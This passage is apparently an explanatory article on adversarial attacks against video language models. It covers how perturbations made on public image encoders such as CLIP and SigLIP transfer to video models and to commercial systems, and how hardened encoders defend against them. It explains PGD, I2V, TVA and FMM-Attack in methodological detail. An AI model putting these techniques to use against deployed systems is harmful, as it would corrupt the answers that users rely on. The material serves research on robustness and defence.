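# Transferring adversarial perturbations from image models to video language models

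## How video language models read a video, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A video language model takes a video and a text question and answers in text. If asked what the person in a kitchen clip is doing, it might answer that a man is pouring oil into a pot. Like other neural networks that process images, these models are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to pixel values computed to make a model err. A viewer barely notices the change, but the model may describe a different scene or produce nonsense.

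Computing a perturbation normally requires access to a model's parameters, which companies often keep private. An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on another model and try it on the private one. If it still works, the perturbation transfers. Video language models give attackers an unusual opportunity to do this, because many of them process each frame with a network taken from a still-image model, and that network is often public. How likely a perturbation is to transfer depends on what happens to the pixels between the video file and the answer.

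### From the file to the answer

A video language model might receive a ten-second clip of a man playing a guitar, filmed at 30 frames per second, with the question "What is the man doing?" Decoding turns the file into 300 frames, each a grid of pixels with three colour values between 0 and 255. The sample code in Hugging Face's *LLaVa-NeXT-Video*, a documentation page for one open model, picks eight frames at equal intervals. For this clip, those are frames 0, 37, 75, 112, 150, 187, 225 and 262, and the other 292 never reach the network. The software then resizes each chosen frame so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, crops the centre, divides every value by 255 and normalises the three colour channels. A perturbation in the original file is therefore resized before it reaches the network.

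The frames then go to the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into feature vectors. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which divides a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of, say, 14 by 14 pixels and computes one vector for each of the 256 squares. CLIP, the best known of these encoders, was trained on 400 million images paired with text, so that an image and a fitting caption have similar vectors. SigLIP, also trained on images and text, is common too. Neither encoder models time, so a design that uses one unaltered encodes each of the eight guitar frames separately.

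Eight frames at 256 vectors each make 2,048 vectors, and the language models behind the early video systems accepted only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens of input. Designers therefore reduce the visual input. Some average features over frames (temporal pooling), and some merge or drop visual tokens (token compression). More frames also help, which makes the input limit harder to meet. In *Video Instruction Tuning with Synthetic Data*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the number of frames had a significant effect on their model LLaVA-Video, and they distributed tokens unevenly across frames to fit in up to three times as many.

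A projector then converts the remaining features into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The language model receives these vectors with the question and generates its answer one token at a time. *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the first attack designed for video language models, writes the answer as Y = g(Q, f(X)), where X is the video, f the part that extracts video features, Q the question and g the language model. Most of these operations are differentiable, so someone who has the model's parameters can calculate how a small change in any pixel of a sampled frame would alter the features or the language model's internal state.

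### Five designs and the parts they reuse

Developers reuse image models because captioned videos are scarce and training on them from scratch is expensive. Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) give these reasons in *Video-ChatGPT* for starting from LLaVA, an image-and-text model that joins CLIP to the language model Vicuna. Video-ChatGPT runs CLIP on every frame, then averages the output over the squares of each frame to get one vector per frame, and separately over time to get one vector per square. A single linear layer converts both sets of vectors into input for the language model. Maaz and colleagues trained only that layer and kept LLaVA's weights for the encoder and the language model.

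Two other models of the same year descend from BLIP-2. This image-and-text model connects an image encoder to a language model through a Q-Former, a small transformer whose learned query vectors gather information from the image features and align it with text. Zhang, Li and Bing (2023), in *Video-LLaMA*, took over BLIP-2's entire vision part, encoder and Q-Former together, and froze it. On top they added markers for each frame's position in time, a second Q-Former that combines the frames, and a linear layer. (Video-LLaMA also has an audio branch, which a change to the pixels does not touch.)

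In *VideoChat*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) inserted a module into the encoder to relate features across time and gave BLIP-2's Q-Former extra queries. They trained these additions and a linear layer while freezing most of the rest. VideoChat is therefore a partial exception to the rule that the encoder handles frames one by one. In a second version, VideoChat-Text, separate recognition tools turn the video into written descriptions, and no visual features reach the language model.

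*Chat-UniVi* (Jin, Takanobu and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, keeps the encoder simple and merges tokens after encoding. It passes 64 frames through CLIP, groups similar frames into events, and averages tokens with similar features within each event. The grouping has no trained parameters, but a trainable projection matrix follows it. Jin and colleagues trained that matrix first, then the matrix and the language model together. They don't list the CLIP encoder among the trained parts in either stage.

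Of the five models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video descends most directly from an image model. Its parent, LLaVA-NeXT, was trained only on images and text, yet it answered questions about videos surprisingly well because it already split large pictures into smaller ones and could treat frames the same way. The video version adds fine-tuning on a mix of videos and images, and average pooling within each frame. Hugging Face lists a CLIP configuration as the default encoder, which specifies the architecture but not whether fine-tuning changed the weights.

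| Model | Vision encoder | Treatment of frames | Projector | Image model it came from | Encoder weights during video training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Averages over space and over time | One linear layer | LLaVA | Frozen |
| VideoChat (embedding version) | ViT-G with an added temporal module | Temporal module inside the encoder | Q-Former with extra queries, then a linear layer | BLIP-2 | Mostly frozen; temporal module trained |
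| Video-LLaMA | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Position markers, then a second Q-Former | BLIP-2's Q-Former, video Q-Former, linear layer | BLIP-2 | Frozen |
| Chat-UniVi | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Groups frames into events, merges similar tokens | Projection matrix | CLIP directly | Not among the trained parts |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | CLIP type | Average pooling within each frame | Small network with a GELU activation | LLaVA-NeXT | Not stated in the documentation |

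"ViT-L/14" means a large vision transformer that splits images into 14-pixel squares, and "ViT-G" means a larger one. The two model families in the table, CLIP and EVA-CLIP, use the same general method but were trained separately, so they share no weights.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024. They appear here because researchers attacked them, and they are poor guides to the best systems of 2026. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large transfer experiment on four of the five, all but Video-ChatGPT. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, it cites the paper in which Zhang and colleagues introduced LLaVA-Video, so it is not quite certain which version the experiment used.

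Developers can also replace a model's encoder with little loss in performance. When Jin and colleagues replaced CLIP with EVA-CLIP in Chat-UniVi, its overall image-understanding score fell from 84.2 to 82.1. An outsider would have trouble noticing such a change from the answers, so an attacker who guesses which encoder a closed system uses may guess wrong.

### The perturbation and its bound

If x is the clean video and δ is the perturbation, a number for every colour value of every pixel, the model receives x + δ. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the usual constraint that the size of δ, by some measure, must not exceed a small budget ε. In work on video, the measure is usually the largest change to any single colour value, called the L∞ norm. With ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, no colour value may change by more than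 16 in either direction, about 6 per cent of the range.

Under this rule, an attack may alter every one of the 150,528 colour values in a frame of 224 by 224 pixels. Other norms allow different perturbations. The L0 norm, for example, counts altered values and so permits a few large changes. FMM-Attack, by Li and colleagues, combines the two ideas. It limits the change to each value to 16 and adds a penalty that favours perturbing few frames.

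Huang and colleagues tried bounds of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and found that larger bounds made the perturbation both stronger and more visible. They chose 16 as a compromise, and because earlier attacks on video classifiers had used it. Papers in this field routinely call such perturbations imperceptible, which is best read as "within the bound", because someone who compares two frames side by side may well see a difference at 16.

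### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Jain and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues. It needs a loss L, a single number that measures how far the model has gone wrong. The loss may compare the model's answer with the true one. It may also compare features inside the model on the clean and the perturbed video, which is what the attacks on video language models tend to do. Each step of PGD applies this formula:

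δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ)), −ε, +ε )

The gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss for every colour value, which is how much the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The sign function keeps only the slope's direction, as +1, −1, or 0 where the slope is flat. The step size α sets how far each value moves. Clipping, the "projection" in the method's name, pulls any value that has moved past the bound back to it. A second clip keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255.

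With the settings that Huang and colleagues used (ε = 16, α = 1 and 50 steps), a pixel's red value that starts at 120 can range from 104 to 136. If the slope at the start is +0.03, its sign is +1, so the value becomes 121. A slope of +3 would give the same result. If the slope stays positive, the value reaches 136 after 16 steps. Each later step would take it to 137, but clipping returns it to 136. If the slope instead turned negative at the fifth step, the value would go from 124 back to 123. A red value that starts at 250 can rise by only 5, because the maximum is 255.

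An adversarial perturbation changes all 150,528 values of a frame at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. Changing one pixel has little effect, but the combined effect can be large. If the model were linear and equally sensitive to every value, the contributions would add up, whereas those of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel. The perturbation would then move the loss about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as typical noise. Real networks are not linear and their sensitivity is uneven, so the figure is only an illustration, but it explains how a change that looks like faint grain can alter an answer when ordinary grain does not.

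When an attack's loss measures the distance between clean and perturbed features, PGD needs a small random start, because the distance is at its minimum at δ = 0 and the gradient there is zero. An untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong answer, raises a loss measured against the true answer. A targeted attack aims for a particular answer, so it lowers a loss measured against that answer instead, and the plus before α becomes a minus.

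### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can run PGD on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and can either query the target many times, inferring from its outputs which changes help, or use transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and uses it against the target. Preparing the video this way requires no queries to the target, so its operator has no suspicious traffic to notice.

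Jain and colleagues add an intermediate category, gray-box, for an attacker who has some component of the target, such as its vision encoder, but not the rest. Huang and colleagues define their attack as black-box because it uses neither the parameters nor the structure of the target. An attack from BLIP-2 on Video-LLaMA formally meets that definition, since the attacker never accesses Video-LLaMA itself. But Video-LLaMA contains BLIP-2's vision encoder and Q-Former with frozen weights (see the table above), so the attacker already has the first stages of the target. An attack from BLIP-2 on Chat-UniVi is the stricter test because it has no such advantage.

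Transfer would matter most against closed commercial systems, where it may be the only practical way to use gradients. Their makers seldom publish the encoder. If a system builds on a public encoder, an attacker can study a large part of the system directly. Otherwise, success depends on different encoders sharing the same weaknesses. There is little research on this for video. Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, but only four were aimed specifically at video.

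### Measuring success

The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly on the clean video that the model answers wrongly on the perturbed one. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and an attack should lower it. The attack success rate alone does not determine accuracy, because a perturbation can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on clean videos and gets 30 of those 60 wrong on the perturbed versions. The attack success rate is 50 per cent. If the model also correctly answers 5 of the 40 questions it first got wrong, its accuracy on the perturbed videos is 35 per cent rather than 30.

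This happens in practice, and in one result from Huang and colleagues the gains outweighed the losses. A perturbation computed on Chat-UniVi had a success rate of 16.33 per cent against LLaVA-NeXT-Video, yet accuracy rose from 48.95 to 50.38 per cent. If both figures rest on the same questions, the model lost about 8 points from answers that became wrong and gained more than 9 from answers that became right. These changes look more like the shuffling that any disturbance of the input might cause than like damage. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of a damaging attack unless accuracy also falls.

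Researchers also report an average attack success rate over several target models. In the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, when the surrogate is also one of the four targets, the average includes its white-box result and so overstates how well the attack transfers.

Deciding whether an answer is right takes some judgement, because the models reply in sentences and the datasets often give a single word. Maaz and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to mark each answer right or wrong and score it from 1 to 5. Huang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini in the same way, with a scale from 0 to 5. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. In their example, the question is "What is the man doing?", the reference is "Play", and the reply "The man is playing the guitar" is marked correct with a score of 5. For captions, they ask for a score from 0 to 100 because they consider older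 measures such as BLEU, which count overlapping words, poorly suited to long descriptions.

The choice of judge affects the scores a good deal. Li and colleagues had two judges mark Video-ChatGPT's answers on clean videos from the ActivityNet dataset, and its accuracy was 0.50 with GPT-3.5 and 0.33 with GPT-4. Without an attack, Chat-UniVi's accuracy on MSVD-QA, a set of short clips with questions, is 69.3 per cent in the paper by Jin and colleagues and 60.89 per cent in the paper by Huang and colleagues. Maaz and colleagues checked their judge by repeating part of the evaluation with an open model, Vicuna. The video models ranked in a broadly similar order, but Video-ChatGPT's consistency score rose from 2.37 to 3.09. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

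An attack also has to lower accuracy clearly more than random noise does before its success is evidence about the gradients used to make it. Li and colleagues included random perturbations, with an average change of 8 per pixel value, as a baseline for Video-ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.45 when GPT-3.5 graded the answers and stayed at 0.33 when GPT-4 graded them.

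## Why a perturbation made on an image encoder can work on a video model

A perturbation computed on an image encoder might mislead a video model because the video model contains that encoder, or because networks trained separately on pictures and on videos respond to the same edges, textures and shapes. If similar features are enough, nearly every video model is at some risk; otherwise, the risk is concentrated in models that share the encoder. The older evidence concerns similar features and comes from video classifiers, which assign each clip one label from a fixed list of actions.

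### Image models against video classifiers

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, attacked video classifiers without using a video model to prepare the attack. Their Image To Video attack, or I2V, takes one frame at a time, runs it through an ordinary image classifier and reads the features at a middle layer. If g(x) stands for those features, I2V looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

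minimise cos( g(x + δ), g(x) ), with no colour value changed by more than ε

The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A classifier scores a label by comparing its final features with that label's weights, and when it classifies correctly, the features and the correct label's weights point in similar directions. Turning the features away from their original direction therefore lowers the correct label's score. Computing the loss also requires no label for the frame, which matters because the image classifiers predict ImageNet's categories, not the actions in the videos.

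Wei and colleagues set ε to 16 and took 60 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, instead of PGD's sign steps. They computed perturbations on four surrogate image classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16. The targets were six video classifiers of three designs, which they trained from scratch on Kinetics-400, a set of clips of 400 human actions, and then fine-tuned on the smaller UCF-101. The surrogates and targets therefore shared no weights. For the test, they chose one video per action that all six targets classified correctly.

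When the attack lowered the cosine in all four image models at once, it fooled the targets at an average rate of 77.88 per cent on Kinetics-400 and 65.68 per cent on UCF-101. With a single surrogate, ResNet-101 did best, at about 75 per cent on Kinetics-400 and 62 per cent on UCF-101, while the other three reached 54 to 58 per cent and 36 to 43 per cent. Wei and colleagues attribute ResNet-101's lead to its similarity to the targets, all of which use three-dimensional versions of ResNet. The targets were unseen, but they resembled one of the surrogates, so the averages might be lower against video models of a very different design.

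Wei and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because image and video models compute similar low-level features, since both use much the same convolution operations. They averaged the features of 400 Kinetics videos and found some similarity between the two kinds of model, but they chose the image layers that most resembled the video models' first block, which biases the comparison towards their explanation. They also tracked the cosine during the attack and found that it fell in the image and video models together, with a correlation close to 1. But any two quantities that decline steadily over 60 steps will correlate strongly, however small one of the declines is. The success rates are better evidence, as is the finding that middle layers made better targets than the first or last ones, because the last layers of an image classifier are the most specialised for ImageNet's categories.

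The choice of loss mattered a great deal. An older feature attack, which makes features more uniform instead of turning them away from the originals, reached only 41 per cent on Kinetics-400 when computed on the same ResNet-101. In a supplement, Wei and colleagues report transferring ten existing attacks between video classifiers of different designs. On UCF-101 the best of these averaged 57.67 per cent, and a basic iterative attack on the label loss averaged between 8 and 17 per cent. An attacker with a video model but a poor loss could thus do worse than one with image models and a good loss. On Kinetics-400, however, attacks computed on one of the video models and refined by a further method beat I2V. Wei and colleagues suspect that this video model captured motion, which an image model cannot.

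I2V treats a video as a set of separate images, and later methods tried to account for time. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim et al., 2023) used image models to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern for use on any video, that makes the features of neighbouring frames dissimilar. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (2023) adds temporal information to frozen image models before using them as surrogates. In its experiments, larger image models produced perturbations that transferred better. DINO, an encoder trained on images without labels, was a better surrogate than CLIP even though the CLIP version was the most accurate at recognising videos, so an encoder's accuracy on a task is evidently a poor guide to how well it works as a surrogate.

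Wei's targets were all classifiers without a public encoder inside them. Huang and colleagues later tried I2V on video language models, many of which contain one.

### Attacking the encoder inside the target

When a target model uses a public, frozen encoder, an attack on that encoder's features is effectively a white-box attack on the model's first stage. Researchers had used this on still images for some years. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) credits AttackVLM with first showing that feature-matching attacks computed on CLIP and BLIP transfer to image-and-text models such as LLaVA.

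Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, applied the idea to video with the Transferable Video Attack (TVA). The attacker has a public encoder, doesn't know the target's task or training data, and sends no queries to the target. Lu and colleagues add that the attacker does not need to know the full architecture. In the main experiments, however, the surrogate is always the encoder or another visual component on which the target was built, so the attacker has to know or guess which component was used. Jain and colleagues would call this gray-box.

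TVA changes pixels step by step to raise the sum of three losses. Let z be the features of a clean frame and z′ those of the perturbed frame. One loss is the distance between them, the sum of |z′ − z| over all features. Raising this distance is the simplest way to make the features wrong, but it doesn't specify how they should change.

The contrastive loss compares frames with each other. For frame i it is:

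−log [ exp(zᵢ · z′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ / τ) ]

The dot measures similarity, the sum runs over all the frames in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose there are two frames and τ is 0.1. If a clean frame has a similarity of 0.9 to its own perturbed version and 0.6 to the other perturbed frame, the fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the attack lowers the first similarity to 0.5, the fraction drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. With τ at 1, the same change would raise the loss only from 0.55 to 0.74. Developers normally minimise such a loss to train an encoder to recognise which items belong together. Lu and colleagues likewise describe it as aligning clean and perturbed features, but TVA maximises the loss, which makes a clean frame less similar to its own perturbed version than to other perturbed frames.

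They average this loss with a mirrored version that starts from the perturbed frame, because the two push the features in different directions. According to their derivation, the original loss pushes a frame's perturbed features directly away from its clean ones, while the mirrored loss also pulls them towards the clean features of other frames. However, the derivation omits the terms through which one perturbed frame enters the other frames' losses. Those terms give the original loss a similar pull towards other frames, so the two losses differ less than the published formulas suggest.

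The last loss is the average of 1 − cos(z′ₜ, z′ₜ₊₁) over pairs of neighbouring frames. Raising it makes the features change more from one frame to the next, much as the attack by Kim and colleagues does.

### How fine-tuning and added parts change the gradient

A developer who builds on a public encoder may fine-tune it, or keep it frozen and train new parts on top. Either way, the finished model's gradient differs from the one the attacker can compute. Lu and colleagues express this difference in a theorem.

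They treat the encoder as a chain of m blocks. Each block has a matrix of slopes, Jᵢ, which records how its outputs change when its inputs change. By the chain rule, the effect of the pixels on the features is the product of these matrices. Fine-tuning adds some change Hᵢ to every one of them. If ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the final output, the ideal step for attacking the fine-tuned model differs from the attacker's step by:

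∇L · [ (J₁ + H₁)(J₂ + H₂)…(Jₘ + Hₘ) − J₁J₂…Jₘ ]

Suppose three blocks each have a single slope, with values 2, −1 and 3, so their product is −6. If fine-tuning changes the slopes to 2.1, −0.9 and 3.2, the product is about −6.05, and an attack that uses only the sign takes exactly the same step. But if a slope of −0.1 becomes +0.1, the product changes sign and the attacker's step now helps the model. Each block in a real encoder has thousands of slopes, so fine-tuning reverses some of the attacker's steps and leaves others unchanged, and small changes can build up from block to block.

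When the developer freezes the encoder and adds a new head, the attacker's and target's input gradients differ by ∇L · H_head · J_encoder, where H_head is the change from the old head to the new one. In a video language model, the new head is the projector and language model. J_encoder is the same for attacker and target, so the new head changes which features affect the answer but not how pixels affect features. An attack that moves the features a long way in many directions therefore has a good chance of moving the ones the language model uses, even if the attacker doesn't know which those are.

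The theorem is more an application of the chain rule than a prediction. It does not limit the size of the difference or show that TVA's contrastive loss reduces it, which Lu and colleagues say is the purpose of the loss. Their experiments on temporal action detection come closer to a test. In this task, a model must find each action in a long video and mark when it starts and ends. Its score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on VideoMAE, an encoder trained on video, with ε at 8. Three of the four detectors used VideoMAE frozen, and the fourth, AdaTAD, used a fine-tuned version.

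On the THUMOS14 dataset, the frozen detectors scored about 50 on clean videos, and AdaTAD, which is fine-tuned, scored 53.17. A standard attack called MI-FGSM cut the frozen detectors' scores to about 7 and AdaTAD's to 19.18. TVA cut them to below 0.5 and 4.07, respectively. Fine-tuning therefore weakened the attacks, as expected from the theorem, but gave little protection. Some of the gap may also come from other differences between AdaTAD and the frozen detectors.

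In the same experiments, the distance loss alone lowered the average score of the four detectors to 9.93. Adding the contrastive loss lowered it to 1.42, while adding the frame-to-frame loss instead lowered it only to 9.07. All three together gave 1.23. The frame-to-frame loss, the only one that is entirely about the order of frames, thus contributed very little. Simple countermeasures, such as dropping, smoothing and resampling frames, raised the average to 13.1 under TVA, still far below the clean score.

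### Three encoders and the video language models built on them

For video language models, Lu and colleagues used three tasks from SEED-Bench, a collection of questions about images and videos. The tasks were recognising an action, predicting the next one, and understanding a procedure. They drew 100 videos at random for each task, again set ε to 8, and treated the encoder as frozen throughout.

The table compares TVA with two plain methods. I-FGSM is nearly the same as the PGD procedure described earlier. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients, not just the latest one. In the detection experiments, these plain methods have scores identical to those of the distance loss alone, which means they also attack the encoder's features and differ from TVA only in lacking the other two losses. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

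| Surrogate and target | Surrogate trained on | I-FGSM, average | MI-FGSM, average | TVA, average | TVA on recognition / prediction / procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind to Video-LLaVA | Video and text | 33.31 | 3.84 | 53.87 | 71.88 / 66.67 / 21.05 |
| Q-Former to VideoChat2 | Images and text (BLIP-2) | 45.28 | 47.02 | 48.42 | 57.14 / 53.85 / 34.38 |
| SigLIP to LLaVA-NeXT | Images and text | 36.86 | 59.05 | 61.39 | 76.06 / 68.57 / 39.53 |

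(The three TVA rates in the first row average 53.20, slightly less than the published 53.87.)

SigLIP learned from still images and captions, although Lu and colleagues call all their surrogates video foundation models. The SigLIP row is therefore the most direct evidence on whether an image encoder is enough, and there TVA adds almost nothing to MI-FGSM, which already averages 59.05 per cent. The percentages imply that TVA overturned six more answers than MI-FGSM on action recognition, one fewer on action prediction and the same number on procedures. The two methods' averages are just as close on MVBench, a larger set of video tasks, at 52.75 and 51.51 per cent. Once the attacker has the target's encoder, most of the attack's success comes from a good general-purpose optimiser. On SEED-Bench, momentum alone added 22 points over I-FGSM, while TVA's additional losses added about two. X-Transfer,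 which relies on an ensemble of surrogates, reached only 32 per cent here, and AnyAttack, which relies on a retrained surrogate, reached only 34 per cent.

The "LLaVA-NeXT" in this experiment is a version made for multiple images, video and 3D scenes. It is a different model from the LLaVA-NeXT-Video described earlier, whose documentation lists a CLIP encoder.

LanguageBind, by contrast, was trained on video and text. With this surrogate, TVA beats the better of the two plain methods by about 20 points, and on MVBench by about 13 (42.10 against 29.52 per cent). Losses that compare frames may well be more effective on an encoder that relates frames to each other, although the detection experiments suggest that most of the gain would come from the contrastive loss. MI-FGSM's drop to 3.84 per cent is hard to explain, since the same method reached 25.79 per cent on MVBench with the same two models.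 Comparing TVA with that figure alone greatly overstates its advantage.

The Q-Former row is harder to interpret because a Q-Former needs an encoder in front of it, and the paper names only the Q-Former, citing BLIP-2. We can safely say only that the three methods scored within about three points of each other. On action recognition, MI-FGSM did better than TVA, with 66.07 per cent against 57.14 per cent.

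These experiments did not test random noise of the same size. Apart from MI-FGSM's unexplained 3.84 per cent, even the weakest attacks overturned between 16 and 27 per cent of answers on average, depending on the pair and the benchmark, so part of the success rates may reflect answers that any disturbance would have changed. The experiments also did not test a mismatched pair, such as a perturbation made on SigLIP and tried on Video-LLaVA, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the effect would survive if the attacker guessed the wrong encoder.

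### Two commercial models

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing a mismatched pair in a short experiment on commercial systems, whose encoders are not public. Perturbations computed on SigLIP succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, both since superseded. The team doubled ε to 16 for this experiment and used only action recognition, TVA's best task on the SigLIP pair.

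Against LLaVA-NeXT, the same surrogate and task had given 76.06 per cent at half that ε. Transfer to the commercial models was therefore clearly weaker, even though the perturbation limit was twice as large. It is also unclear how many of the changed answers were due to transfer rather than to general disturbance of the video. Two of the weaker attacks on LLaVA-NeXT overturned 21 and 28 per cent of its action-recognition answers at ε = 8, and Lu and colleagues give no figure for noise, or for any rival method, on either commercial model. Disturbance alone is a less likely explanation for the 48.8 per cent on Gemini than for the 33.3 per cent on GPT-5 mini. SigLIP comes from Google, so a related encoder in Gemini could explain the gap, but that is a guess, and the evidence is limited to a single task with at most 100 videos.

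Work on still images suggests the same. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) says that commercial models may inherit the weaknesses of their vision encoders, but that earlier targeted attacks on these models had limited success. It attributes this partly to the surrogate's gradients, which can favour similarities that other encoders do not share.

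### Replacing the encoder with a hardened one

If the attack works through the encoder, replacing the encoder with one that resists perturbations should weaken the attack, even with the projector and language model unchanged. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image-and-text models.

FARE fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed images. For each training image, PGD searches within the bound for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from those the original CLIP produces for the clean image. FARE then trains the encoder to reduce that distance. The method requires no labels, and two passes over ImageNet take about 0.2 per cent of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The features of clean images stay close to the old ones, so the new encoder can replace the old one in an existing model without retraining. TeCoA, an earlier method, uses the names of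 ImageNet's categories to train CLIP to resist perturbations, and it preserves less of CLIP's original behaviour.

Schlarmann and colleagues used two models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, that share a CLIP encoder but have different language models and connect vision to language differently. They computed perturbations with ε = 4 on one model and tested the perturbed images on the other. The table gives LLaVA's CIDEr scores, which measure how closely its image captions agree with captions written by people. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 100. The small number after each method is the ε used in hardening.

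| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Images perturbed on OpenFlamingo with plain CLIP | White-box attack on this version of LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 98.4 | 102.5 | 30.3 |
| FARE, 2 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |

With plain CLIP in both models, the perturbation cut LLaVA's score by more than three quarters, even though the two models have different language models. It did no visible damage when the encoder was hardened. The transfer scores were slightly above the clean ones, but the clean scores come from the full dataset and the transfer scores from 500 images. In the reverse direction, perturbations from LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3 with plain CLIP, and to no less than 65 with any of the hardened versions.

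Only the encoder's weights changed between the rows, so this is strong evidence that the weights determine whether the attack works. But a hardened encoder is not necessarily safe from transfer. The attacker in this experiment still used plain CLIP, and one who knew about the replacement could download the hardened encoder and attack that. The best version loses more than half its score in the white-box column, which gives an idea of what to expect from such an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues also did not try an ordinary encoder with different weights. It might have resisted perturbations made for CLIP too, in which case some of the protection would come from having different weights rather than from hardening.

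Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, kept plain CLIP as LLaVA's encoder and trained the projector and language model on perturbed images. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent, and their strongest white-box attack, with ε = 8, still reduced both to zero. The same training helped when the encoder had been hardened beforehand. Under that attack, accuracy on questions rose from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. A language model apparently cannot learn to compensate when an attacker can freely change the features it receives.

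Malik and colleagues also added random noise to perturbed images before LLaVA processed them. With plain CLIP, the noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of perturbed images and their clean originals from 0.53 to 0.71, and the model recovered much of its performance. With their hardened version of CLIP, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise. They conclude that the damage passes mainly through the visual encoder. The noise still worked against an attacker who expected it, but they do not claim that it would work against one with full knowledge of the defence.

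Robustness depends heavily on how the encoder was hardened. FARE keeps its features close to CLIP's so that it can replace CLIP in existing models, and Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust it can become. They instead trained LLaVA around an encoder that had been trained from the start on perturbed images and captions at large scale. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had already done this with encoders of up to a billion parameters. Under the strongest attack, the average caption score was 1.1 with plain CLIP, 13.0 with FARE and 41.6 with the new encoder. An encoder hardened on ImageNet images without captions scored 7.3, so the captions seem to matter as much as the scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, found that captions also help in fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Their hardened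 CLIP goes into LLaVA without retraining and outperformed TeCoA and FARE on captioning and question answering at the small bound of ε = 2.

A hardened encoder can also stop an attacker from choosing the answer when the perturbation is small. *Sim-CLIP* (2024), which is related to FARE, reduced the success of targeted attacks at ε = 4 from 100 per cent to zero. FARE did the same in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. When Malik and colleagues raised ε to 8, targeted attacks on LLaVA with FARE largely succeeded again. Attacks on video usually allow an ε of at least 8, and often 16.

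Robust encoders tend to be less accurate on unperturbed images, which may explain why developers do not adopt them. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that FARE and TeCoA lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, by roughly 45 and 50 percentage points. But the paper's own encoder, trained on perturbed images from the start, matched ordinary CLIP models on clean data. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested encoders on natural variation instead of computed perturbations and found that robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

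All of these experiments used still images. A hardened encoder ought to help a video model that encodes each frame separately, since the encoder performs the same task on every frame, but none of these studies tested this. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) recommends adversarial training for video language models as future work. The untargeted attack in that paper would be a weak test of whether hardening helps, because the largest average drop it caused among the open models was 7.5 points. Video-ChatGPT, which uses a frozen, unhardened CLIP encoder, scored 4.5 points higher on the perturbed videos than on the clean ones.

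## The optical-flow attack and garbled answers

I2V and TVA disturb the features of a vision network without using the language model. FMM-Attack, which Li and colleagues presented in March 2024, disturbs both the features extracted from the video and the internal state of the language model. It is a white-box attack, although Li and colleagues also tried its perturbations on a second model. Its oddest effect is that it can make a model answer a question about a video with garbled text, such as a row of sixes.

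### Choosing the frames and computing the perturbation

FMM-Attack first uses a network called LiteFlowNet to compute optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. It then averages the size of the movements in each frame and perturbs only the K frames with the highest averages. In a 300-frame clip with K set to 60, the other 240 frames are unchanged. Li and colleagues call the share of unchanged frames the sparsity, which is 80 per cent here.

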